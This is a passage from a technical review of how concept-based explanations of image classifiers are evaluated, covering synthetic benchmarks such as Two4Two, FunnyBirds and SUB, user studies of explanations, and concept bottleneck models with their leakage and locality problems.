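On the synthetic images, the best network led to the right rule 96.7% of the time. Its concept detectors were right 92.8% of the time on average, so if their errors were independent, all eight concepts in a rule would be right in only about 55% of images. Choosing from a list of six rules is much easier than working out a rule from scratch, but the choice can still be wrong when the class is right. A ConvNeXt V2 without supervised fine-tuning got the class right 94.7% of the time but the rule only 54.0% of the time, little better than guessing between the two rules of the correct class.

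The ResNet-50 results are the clearest evidence that these rules don't explain the classifier. The model classified 39.0% of the images correctly, while the rules FLUENT chose implied the right class for 85.3%. A rule that contradicts the classifier's answer can't be the reason for it, and the paper states that FLUENT does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

Across all twelve networks, rule accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 96.7% on the synthetic images and from 43.8% to 98.2% on the bees. The similar ranges are not evidence that the result carries over to photographs. Each group of bees has one rule, so finding the rule for a bee means identifying its group, and for every network the classifier identified the group better on its own. Nobody checked which features were visible in each photograph, so every bumble bee counts as fuzzy. All 600 test photographs were also used to estimate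 how often the classifier was wrong.

### One concept per shape

In the shapes test of Yeh and colleagues, each true concept is a separate object that occurs independently of the others, and only its presence matters. This suits methods that compare patches. If the network recognised a cross by the point where its two bars meet, the closest patches would still all show crosses, the raters would still answer "cross", and alignment could still be perfect. The test can show that a method has found what separates crosses from other shapes, but not which property of the cross the network uses.

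Concepts that share an object are harder to recover. A striped triangle in Elements belongs under both "striped" and "triangle", but k-means must put the patch containing it in a single cluster. Factorisation could in principle assign it to both, but the shapes test cannot show whether it does.

Yeh and colleagues also scored which shapes their method found, but not the importance that ConceptSHAP gave them. The correct importance values would be easy to find for a network that follows the rules. The five relevant shapes have only 32 combinations, so one could calculate the best possible accuracy for every subset of shapes, and then the exact ConceptSHAP values from those accuracies.

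The shapes appear independently of one another, so this experiment doesn't test what happens when they are correlated. If one of the irrelevant shapes always appeared together with the cross, it would predict the labels equally well, and $g$ could learn to turn its score into the activations that a cross produces. Completeness would then be just as high for the wrong shape. Things often appear together like this in photographs. In the animal images, the method found a grass concept that was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, but its ConceptSHAP score doesn't measure whether the network would still recognise a rabbit on a carpet.

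## A user study with two invented animals

The students in Yeh and colleagues' shapes test only had to recognise concepts. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can also use explanations to work out what a network relies on. They trained a network to tell two invented animals apart and measured which of the animals' properties affected its output. They then asked 240 people to identify those properties, each using one of three kinds of explanation.

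Invented animals have the advantage that nobody has prior knowledge of them. Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), who introduced the image generator in *Two4Two*, mention an earlier study with photographs in which some participants started reasoning about horse-riding equipment. Such participants may judge a classifier by what they would look for themselves. Medical images would require experts, who are hard to recruit. BAM's pasted dogs look so out of place that participants might suspect the background immediately.

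### Peeky and Stretchy

The two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each consist of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs always sticks out at its end of the spine, and the other pair can slide inwards or outwards. A number between 0 and 1 gives the position of the sliding pair. A Peeky has this pair further in, at 0.52 or below, and a Stretchy has it further out, at 0.48 or above. Between 0.48 and 0.52, the two animals are equally likely.

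This overlap gives the network a reason to use other clues. Sixt and colleagues tied two more properties to the animals, in different ways:

| Property | Pattern in the images | Helps once the legs are known? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the animal | Where the legs are ambiguous, Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue; the pattern fades as the legs become clearer | Yes |
| Shape of the blocks | Clear Peekies are mostly cubic and clear Stretchies mostly round; near the middle, all shapes are equally common | No |
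| Background colour and posture | No connection with the animal | No |

Shape is a good clue across the whole dataset, and a better one than colour, but it adds no information beyond the legs. Colour helps in exactly the cases where the legs don't distinguish the two animals.

If each animal's leg position is spread evenly over its range, only about 8% of the images fall in the overlap (0.04/0.52), and a network that used only the legs would be right about 96% of the time. The network in the study was right on 96.7% of the test images, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether it used colour.

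### What the network relied on

The generator can render the same animal with only one property changed. Sixt and colleagues compared the network's output on many such pairs of images. This output is the logit, a number whose sign determines whether the animal is classified as Peeky or Stretchy and whose size indicates how certain the classification is.

| Changed property | Answer flips | Median change in output | $R^2$ |
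|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.886 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.605 | 0.000 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.669 | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.523 | 0.006 |

Changing the block shape causes hardly more flips than bending or rotation, which have nothing to do with the class. Almost any disturbance can flip the output when an image is close to the boundary between the two answers. The $R^2$ column separates the properties much better. It gives the share of the variation in the output changes that a straight line can predict from the change in the property. $R^2$ is high if making an animal redder always moves the output towards Stretchy, and close to zero if a new background moves it towards Stretchy in some images and towards Peeky in others.

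But $R^2$ can mislead too. Rotating the animal changes the output more than changing its block shape does (0.669 against 0.577). If some viewing angles hid the legs and made the network less certain, rotation would lower the output for one animal and raise it for the other. $R^2$ would then be close to zero even though the effect is real and easy to explain. The causal concept effect would also be close to zero, because it averages signed changes, and the increases and decreases would cancel.

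Sixt and colleagues set the correct answers before collecting data: legs, colour and shape are relevant, and background and posture are not. This is reasonable if "relevant" means that a property makes the network favour one of the animals. But a participant could reasonably call posture relevant because it affects the output, and the study would count that answer as wrong.

### Three explanations of one network

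Each participant saw a grid of ten rows and five columns, so the number of images was the same for all three explanations.

The simplest explanation, used as the baseline, was a grid of randomly selected images sorted by the network's output. Its columns ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. Participants could look for common features within a column and compare the two ends of the grid.

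For the concept explanation, Sixt and colleagues adapted ICE, the factorisation method described earlier. They split the activations of a middle layer into ten components and kept the five whose presence correlated most with the output. They showed each concept in two rows of example images and highlighted the region where the concept was present.

The third group saw counterfactuals. For these, Sixt and colleagues made the classifier itself an invertible neural network, which can turn its features back into an image without loss. If $\varphi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of features $z$, the output is

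$$f(x)=w^{\top}z+b,\qquad z=\varphi(x),$$

and the counterfactual is

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w),\qquad f(\tilde x)=f(x)+\alpha\,w^{\top}w .$$

Adding $\alpha w$ to the features, where $w$ are the weights, changes the output by $\alpha w^{\top}w$, and running the network backwards shows what the changed animal looks like. If $w^{\top}w=4$, a step of $\alpha=0.5$ raises the output by 2. Each row of the grid showed one animal at five such steps. The classifier and the generator are the same network here, whereas Goyal and colleagues needed a separate generator to edit images, and its errors could be mistaken for properties of the classifier.

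### What participants found

Sixt and colleagues first checked that the sorted images left room for improvement. They recruited 50 people and analysed the answers of 43. Of these, 86% recognised that the legs were relevant, but only 49% recognised that colour was (P < 0.0001 for the difference). The 2021 study by Schuessler and colleagues had a similar result with 30 people, a larger grid and biases in colour and rotation. There, 83% found the main feature, 43% found colour and 47% found rotation.

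For the main study, the researchers preregistered the predictions that counterfactuals would do better than sorted images and that concepts would do worse. They recruited 240 people with an academic degree through Prolific, an online platform, and assigned 80 to each explanation. Participants watched three tutorial videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and earned a bonus for each right answer. They marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant and gave a reason. After reading the reasons, two annotators excluded 48 people who had copied and pasted their answers or had badly misunderstood the task, which left 192.

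| Correct answers | Sorted images (71 people) | Concepts (59) | Counterfactuals (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

The paper's text gives 31.7% as the overall figure for concepts, but the 32.2% in its table is the average of the five properties.

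The concept group did significantly worse than the group with sorted images (P < 0.001), with a large effect (r = 0.778). The study excluded 21 people from the concept group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the group with sorted images. These uneven exclusions can't explain the difference, because the concept group would have averaged only about 50% even if all 21 people excluded from it had answered every question correctly.

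Counterfactuals beat sorted images by less than 4 percentage points overall, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.441). The two groups that saw sorted images differed from each other by more than that. The group in the preliminary study averaged 73.4%, 7 points less than the group in the main study. For single properties, counterfactuals were better on legs (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033) and worse on background (P = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons, but they corrected the P values for the number of tests.

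### Faint changes in the background

Sixt and colleagues looked into why the counterfactuals misled people about the background. They trained a second network to estimate each property from an image and applied it to the counterfactuals. On scales from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.662 on average within a row, block shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by only 0.045.

In their written reasons, 29 participants said that the background didn't change, and 21 said that it did. Of those 21, 9 thought the change too slight to matter, and 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Those 12 gave all but one of the group's 13 wrong answers on background. The participants had looked carefully and followed the instructions, so the fault lies with the counterfactuals, which should have left the background unchanged.

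The measurements also show that block shape changed almost as much as leg position, even though changing the legs moves the output more than four times as far as changing the shape does. Anyone who judged importance by the amount of visible change would greatly overrate shape. Round blocks usually go with a Stretchy's legs in the training images, so the direction that separates the animals may change both together. The questionnaire could not detect whether participants overrated shape, because they only had to say whether it was relevant.

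### What sorted images can show

The good result for sorted images also needs a qualification. The grid shows how properties vary with the network's output across the dataset. This is an informal version of ConExp, the comparison without an intervention, and has the same weakness. Even if the network had used only the legs, most animals at the Stretchy end of the grid would be round, and participants would conclude that the network relied on shape.

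Colour affects the network more than shape does on all three measures, but 93% of the participants who saw sorted images recognised shape as relevant and only 59% recognised colour. Their success matched how visible the correlation was in the images rather than how much the network used it. Many participants also expected a relevant property to hold without exception. One ruled out colour because there were blue animals of both kinds, and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias.

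The study couldn't penalise this mistake, because every property that correlated with the animals also counted as relevant. A fairer test would include a property that correlates with the label but that the network ignores. Alternatively, the researchers could have filled the grid with images from an unbiased version of the dataset, which they had. Round and cubic blocks would then be equally common in both animals, and any pattern in the sorted images would have to come from the network.

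### Why the concepts did so badly

An overall score of 32% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and worse even than the 40% from marking everything as irrelevant. About 81% of the concept group called the background relevant, while only 46% called the legs relevant. Sixt and colleagues report that participants found the concepts hard to interpret, but confusion alone should produce a score near 50%. The paper doesn't identify what pushed these people towards the wrong answers. Checking the raw data might reveal a mundane cause, such as reversed scoring.

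The participants' written reasons show what confused them. Many expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and in every image. One participant expected only the legs to be highlighted but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted" and concluded that the legs were irrelevant. Others pointed out that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation was relevant. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that features in the same place would be hard to tell apart, as they are in a heatmap.

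That is a fault of the display, but the concepts themselves were probably poor too. Their correlations with the network's output ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so each concept accounted for between 4% and 12% of the variation in the output (the correlation squared). Because leg position dominates that output, none of the five concepts can have captured it well, and clearer pictures of them would not have helped participants find the legs.

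ICE may have done poorly because it had to be adapted to this network. It needs activations without negative values, which the invertible network doesn't provide, so Sixt and colleagues had to use ordinary matrix factorisation, in which components can cancel each other out. An invertible network also has to retain everything about the image, including the background, so that it can reconstruct it, whereas an ordinary classifier can discard more of what is irrelevant to its output. Changing the background moved the network's features further than changing the animal's colour did, but in a direction that barely affected the output. A factorisation fitted to reproduce the activations will use some of its components for such irrelevant variation.

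The comparison was also uneven, because the other two explanations arranged images by the network's output, while the concept grid didn't show the output. Sixt and colleagues left it out because the concepts were so weakly related to it that labelling them "more Peeky" or "more Stretchy" would have confused people. This is understandable, but the concept group had to work out which features affected the network's output without seeing that output.

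The study is therefore good evidence against this version of ICE on this network with this display, but weaker evidence against discovered concepts in general. It therefore also gives weaker support to the researchers' expectation that a method that fails here will also fail on natural images with overlapping features. Running ICE on an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same animals would show how much of the failure came from the adaptation. Checking how well the concepts reproduce the network's output before showing them to participants would catch concepts that have no chance of helping them.

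### Concept images made by hand

Two later experiments used no discovery method. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 people photographs of a person near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's classification of whether the situation was dangerous. Müller assembled the concept images by hand. If the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, the concept images might show five people walking on tracks or five people doing various things on tracks.

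Participants had little trouble seeing what such images had in common. When the concept matched the photograph closely, 94% of their descriptions mentioned the person's relation to the tracks. They had more difficulty using the concept to judge the AI. If the images all involve the tracks but show different actions, this suggests that the AI responds to the danger and ignores the details. Yet participants rated the AI's performance at 54.8 out of 100 in this case, about the same as when all five images showed the same wrong action (56.6), and lower than for a close match (62.8).

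Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, used the same scenario to study reliance on an irrelevant background. They independently manipulated the person's distance from the tracks, direction, action and background in the concept images. All five concept images shared a feature with the classified photograph if the AI used that feature; otherwise, the feature varied. The 59 participants had learned from a video that concept images can be too similar, which casts doubt on whether the AI will work in new situations.

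| Feature | Average rating when it stays the same | When it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The small difference for background was not significant. Participants should have given lower ratings when the background stayed the same, since this meant the AI relied on it, but only 5 of the 59 clearly did. When the distance varied, participants even preferred a constant background.

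These ratings don't show that people failed to notice the reliance on the background, because nobody asked them about it. They rated how well the AI had done its job, and someone might notice the repeated background without minding it. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered the easier question of whether the features in the pictures matter for danger. Sixt and colleagues asked whether a property is relevant to the system, which is closer to what an explanation should reveal. Still, the two railway studies make it less likely that better concepts alone would have solved the problem in Two4Two, because people can read a clean concept and still draw the wrong conclusion about the classifier.

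### Concepts with names

Each concept in a concept bottleneck model has a name, so users don't have to interpret groups of pictures. They can also change a concept and see how the prediction changes. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this on generated images of playing cards. The model detected concepts such as the total of the player's hand and then recommended a move in Blackjack. They also made a second model, lowering its accuracy from 98.9% to 81.3% by training it on images in which the aces and sevens came from a differently styled deck.

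The 104 players agreed with the model more often when they had the concepts, but they did not play significantly better. Only 23 of the 52 people who could change concepts did so. Furby and colleagues count agreement as a sign of trust and found that some of this trust was misplaced. A parallel study with 12 skin specialists also found no significant gain in accuracy.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, are somewhat more positive. In their two experiments, a total of 705 participants classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each model used six concepts and was wrong on two of the ten items each participant saw. On the emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with its concepts as well, though the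 last two figures did not differ significantly. When the model was wrong, however, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only its answer. Across both experiments, concepts improved accuracy only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people changed them.

This agrees with part of the Two4Two result. Changing an input and watching the model's output seems to help people, and counterfactuals show them a fixed set of such changes. But Bogani and colleagues measured whether people classified emails and birds correctly, which people can do without understanding what the model relies on.

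Other recent studies measure whether people can recognise concepts. *ConEx* (2026) asked 58 people to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts and to describe each concept in a word or two. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) asked 72 people to pick out the image that didn't belong. Sixt and colleagues object that such tasks can't measure what people have learned about the model.

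Two study designs would help to tell whether a concept or its display is at fault. *FaCT* (2025) showed the same concepts to some people with highlighting and to others without it. The same comparison in Two4Two would reveal whether its highlighting did more harm than good. *VisionLogic* (2025) drew the concepts of ACE and CRAFT in the same kind of bounding boxes as its own, then tested whether people could predict the classifier's answers on new images. The task in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closest to looking for biases. Its participants saw the concepts that a model had used and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the object, whereas participants in Two4Two had to find out which properties the classifier used.

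## Rendered birds and photographed birds

Bogani and colleagues asked whether named concepts help people classify sparrows, which does not settle whether the model found those concepts in the picture. Birds are convenient for checking this because researchers have both rendered and photographed sets. They can remove a wing from a rendered bird, but with photographs they can only ask people what they see.

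### Removing parts in FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) makes birds from 4 kinds of beak, 3 of eyes, 4 of feet, 9 of tail and 6 of wings. These parts allow 2,592 different birds, and the paper selects 50 of them at random as species. A program attaches a species' five parts to a neutral body and varies the viewpoint, lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

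To measure a part's importance, the researchers render the same scene without it and record how far the network's output for the species falls. They also remove up to five parts at random from half of the training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, they label all of those species as equally correct.

Explanations come in different forms, so Hesse and colleagues first reduce each one to an importance score for every part and a list of the important parts. For a heatmap, a part's importance is the sum of the values inside it, and the list contains every part with more than $t$% of the total. They then score three properties on a scale from 0 to 1.

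Completeness measures whether the list contains what the network relies on. The listed parts should be enough to identify the species, and the network's prediction should stay the same when only these parts remain and change when they are removed. An explanation that listed everything would pass these tests, so half of the score depends on leaving out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%. Hesse and colleagues choose the $t$ that best balances the two halves, so each method is scored at its most favorable setting.

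Correctness measures whether the importance scores are in the right order:

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n ,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation, on image $n$, between the five importance scores and the five measured drops in output. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives 0, and unrelated scores average 0.5.

Contrastivity measures whether the explanation changes with the species being explained. Suppose a bird has the beak and feet of species A and the wings and tail of species B. The explanation for A should give more weight to the beak and feet than the explanation for B does, and less to the wings and tail. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

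The table shows nine of the 24 combinations of method and network. BagNet is a network that classifies small patches of an image separately and adds up the results. RISE hides random regions of the image and records the network's output. ProtoPNet compares patches of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training images that stand for a class.

| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
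|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | Vision transformer | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | Vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| RISE | Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
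| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

BagNet had the highest average across the three scores, 0.90. This is plausible because it processes patches almost independently, so a heatmap can describe it well. Among methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients did best on average. Grad-CAM slightly beat it on VGG16 but fell well behind on the other two networks, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another. LIME's average of about 0.3 is misleadingly low because Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for correctness and contrastivity, which aren't defined for its yes-or-no maps. Its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91.

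Correctness was the weakest property overall. The best score, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.59, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods do not reliably convey relative importance, or that a heatmap is too simple a summary of the network.

A third reason may be that the dataset uses only 50 of 2,592 part combinations, so four parts nearly always identify a species. If the species were drawn at random, a bird without its tail would still fit only one species about 86% of the time, and a bird without its eyes about 96%. The network then learns from the training labels to remain certain when a part is missing, so the five drops in output may be small and their order may mean little. Publishing the size of the drops alongside the rank correlations would show whether this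 is a problem.

### From one bird to a whole species

Each of these scores measures the quality of an explanation of a single image. Averaging a score over 500 images shows how good a method's local explanations usually are, but it doesn't produce a global explanation.

Averaging the measured drops over all images of a species would be more useful, because it would give the causal concept effect of having the part. This effect could serve as the ground truth for a claim such as "the network recognises this species mainly by its tail". Averaging would also reduce the influence of accidents in individual images, such as a tail hidden behind the body.

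Averaging would also hide some errors. Suppose removing the beak lowers the output by 4 in one picture and by 0 in another, while a heatmap method gives the beak a score of 0 in the first and 4 in the second. The method is wrong about both pictures, but both averages are 2, so it would look perfect for the species.

The average also would not show whether the tail's shape or its colour matters. That would require pairs of tails that differ in only one of these properties.

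ProtoPNet comes closest to a global explanation here because its prototypes belong to classes rather than to single images. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to a prototype. Only 51% touched the same kind of part as the prototype, such as a beak matched with a beak. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts at once.

### Concept bottleneck models

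A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the class from those concepts:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

The second stage, $f$, is usually a single linear layer, so its weights are a global explanation that people can read. If the weight from "yellow crown" to a species is 3, raising that concept's value by 1 always adds 3 points to the species' score. This part of the explanation is correct by construction, but $g$ is doubtful because its "yellow crown" output may depend on something other than the crown.

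Training $g$ requires images with concept labels. The CUB collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 312 attributes, and studies of concept bottleneck models typically use 112 of these. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model needs fewer labels. It starts from an ordinary trained classifier and learns a CAV for each concept from roughly 100 example images. The concept value $\hat u_j$ is the dot product of the CAV with the image's activations, and only the last layer remains to be trained:

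$$\text{score}_k=\sum_j\theta_{jk}\hat u_j+b_k ,$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for species $k$.

### Three measures on photographs

The benchmark in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* compares post-hoc concept bottleneck models with the human annotations of the CUB photographs, using three measures.

The global importance measure compares the weights of a concept across the 200 species with a table $V$ of the concepts that annotators assigned to each species:

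$$\rho_j=\cos(\theta_{j,:},V_{j,:}).$$

One variant replaces the weights with the average concept values, and another uses the product of the weights and those averages. All three versions can also compare species instead of concepts. A score near 1 would mean close agreement. The scores varied widely, many were negative, and the one for "black eye colour" was −0.63.

A low similarity does not necessarily mean that the explanation misdescribes the model. The table lists a species' visible features, but the weights depend on how well those features separate it from other species, and black eyes help little if many species have them. The similarity can also change when the predictions do not. For example, if only the first of three species has the concept and their weights are 2, −1 and −1, the similarity is 0.82. Subtracting 3 from each weight lowers the similarity to −0.17, but it changes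 all three scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same.

The other two measures concern single images. To measure existence, the researchers rank the concepts by their contribution to the predicted species, $\theta_{jk}\hat u_j$, and check the annotations to see whether the top ones are present. The top concept was present in 49% of all test images and in 55% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black.

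This result is less serious than it sounds, because a concept can support a classification by being absent. A negative concept value multiplied by a negative weight adds to the score. The explanation then means "it has no white throat", which is true of the redstart, but the measure counts it as an error. When the researchers ranked concepts by their values alone, the top concept was present in 84% of images. The model therefore seems to detect many concepts, and some of the counted errors may be valid reasons based on absence. Reporting the signs of the values would show how many.

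The location test uses the CAV to map where in the image the concept's value comes from. It then checks whether the brightest part of the map contains the annotated centre of the relevant body part.

| Share of the image kept | Contains the right point (top concept) | Random region of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The last column, which is simple arithmetic, makes the result look worse because the maps are only slightly better than random regions, and a map that just highlighted the whole bird should easily beat chance. The researchers describe all three measures as sanity checks and expect ordinary concept bottleneck models, trained with labels for each image, to do better.

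### Looking in the right place

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested those ordinary models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that is enough to decide whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if its prediction for the concept doesn't change when the rest of the image does.

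The leakage measure searches for the pixel changes outside the concept's region that alter the prediction most. The intervention measure compares images that match on the concept but differ elsewhere. The masking measure blackens either the concept's own region or that of an unrelated concept.

Their synthetic images have between one and eight positions, each with a triangle or a square, and the shape at each position is independent of the others. They also used CUB and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, with ten kinds of object as the concepts. The table shows how much masking changed the predicted probability of a concept in a standard concept bottleneck model.

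| Images | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the shapes, we would expect an average change of 0.5 from a model that uses only the region containing the shape. Once the shape is hidden, such a model must give the same probability $p$ of "triangle" whichever shape was there. If triangles and squares are equally common, the prediction changes by $1-p$ on half of the images and by $p$ on the other half, which averages 0.5.

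On CUB, masking the bird's tail affected the prediction of tail colour hardly more than masking another part did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the tail's colour from the body or head. The order of the three datasets fits this explanation, since the shapes are independent, objects in a scene are somewhat related, and a bird's species determines most of its parts. The low absolute values on the photographs are less informative, because if the model already predicts that a concept is absent, blacking out its region may not change the prediction.

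Raman and colleagues also prove a bound on how well a model could predict a concept without using the part of the image that shows it. Suppose $s$ other concepts, each present with probability at least $\beta$, indicate the value of the hidden concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. A prediction based on them alone then has an error of at most $\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.3$ and $s=10$, this is about 0.08, so the model could be right 92% of the time with the tail hidden. The second term relies on the other concepts occurring independently, which the parts of real birds don't, so the true error could be higher.

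The results on the shapes look much worse by the leakage measure. Every model classified the shapes perfectly, but leakage was at least 0.4 for all of them and reached 1.0 for the deepest, which means that some change outside the region could completely reverse a prediction. Correlated concepts can't explain this, because the shapes offer no shortcut to learn. But the search may change pixels in ways that no drawing would, so leakage is better evidence of a model's fragility than of what it normally relies on.

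The difference matters for newer kinds of concept bottleneck model. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, and probabilistic ones also represent its uncertainty. Raman and colleagues call both a potential remedy because their leakage on the shapes was lower (0.72 and 0.64). The masking results suggest the opposite, because masking the wrong shape changed the concept embedding model's prediction almost as much as masking the right one (0.355 against 0.380).

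### Birds with one attribute changed

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) combines some of the control of FunnyBirds with some of the realism of CUB's photographs. It generates realistic pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Given only this description, an image generator tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. *SUB* therefore generates a second image at the same time, of a bird that has the new attribute, and ties the two images together in the early steps of generation. After automatic filtering and checks of samples by eye, the dataset has 38,400 images of 33 species.

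The standard concept bottleneck model, with its two stages trained separately, predicted 96.7% of the concepts on CUB correctly. On the new images, it detected the substituted attribute 40.8% of the time and still predicted the bird's original one 48.4% of the time. People identified the new attribute 94% of the time. A concept embedding model was the best at detecting the new attribute (45.7%) and predicted the original one only 12.8% of the time, although it was less accurate on CUB.

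Bader and colleagues stress that no model beat the 50% expected from guessing. This comparison is a little unfair, because a model that rarely reports any attribute will score low on new attributes and high on removed ones. One model detected 0.39% of the new attributes and never reported an old one. The standard model's tendency to report the old attribute instead of the new one is better evidence that it infers concepts from the species. Some errors may still occur because generated images look unfamiliar, and testing the models on unaltered generated birds would show how many.

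The usual training labels encourage this behaviour. Because individual CUB annotations are noisy, researchers commonly give all photographs of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. Bader and colleagues checked 17 attributes and found that, where the species label marks an attribute as present, only 57.5% of the labels on individual photographs match. Species labels train a model to predict a yellow crown even when the crown is out of sight, and the easiest way to do that is to recognise the species.

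### Robots and Sudoku boards

On CUB, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the labels or the model's design. The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues separate the two causes by changing one while keeping the other fixed.

The first task is to classify drawings of invented robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". A known formula determines the probability of each label from body parts such as the mouth, knees and feet. The researchers then correct the model's concepts, as a human expert might, and measure whether its answers improve. An ordinary neural network without concepts reaches 88% accuracy.

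| Concepts given to a standard model | Accuracy before correction | After correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the formula | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |

The difference between the rows comes from the data. The formula only uses whether the feet are pointy or flat, but an annotator would list the six foot shapes in the training images, and the test images contain ten. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot shape, all six foot concepts are false, so no correction can indicate that its feet are pointy. After every correction, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

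Three newer designs pass on information beyond the listed concepts, so they could in principle make up for the missing one. None of them outperformed the ordinary network, and Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause:

- The concept embedding model had encoded the shape of unfamiliar feet. A classifier trained on its vectors for such robots recovered the shape with 99% accuracy, but the model's own second stage hardly used this information.
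- The probabilistic model replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For knees, which were undetectable at the low image resolution, the two vectors were nearly identical, so the correction conveyed almost nothing.
- The energy-based model, which learns concepts and labels together, became 8 percentage points more accurate when the researchers retrained it without the concepts. Learning an incomplete set of concepts had made its encoding of the image worse.

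When AI models wrote or labelled the concepts, correcting them with the true answers usually made the classifiers less accurate. To find out why, the researchers "corrected" each concept with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. With concepts written by a language model, the standard model's accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same drop as with the true answers. The precise values of the model's concept outputs evidently carried other information about the image, a problem known as concept leakage. Correcting a concept erases that information even when the yes-or-no answer stays the same.

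In the second task, a model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts are the rows, columns and blocks, and a board is valid only if all of them are correct. If the model misjudged each concept 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 24% of boards would have at least one misjudged concept. At 3%, about 56% would. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, the share of boards with at least one misjudged concept rose similarly, from a quarter to more than half.

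Skirzyński and colleagues let each model leave some boards to a person but required 99% accuracy on the boards it labelled. At the higher resolution, the standard concept model labelled 80% of the boards and the ordinary network labelled 3%. They think this is because the concept model splits the task into two easier ones. But the concept model also pools the digits by row, column and block, while the ordinary network has to learn these groups. Testing an ordinary network with the same pooling would show how much of the advantage comes from the concepts.

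Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the correction test on real images, with one model trained on human concept labels and another on automatic ones. On the Derm7pt skin lesions, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% with the clinicians' labels and lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% with automatic labels. On 25 CUB species, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% with human labels and fell from 84.8% to 44.5% with automatic ones, though these figures come from a single run. The CUB model with automatic labels was thus much more accurate before correction, even though its concepts were less meaningful. The effect had the same direction on photographs as on drawn robots, but its size varied greatly.

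## Image editing on faces, leaves and retinas

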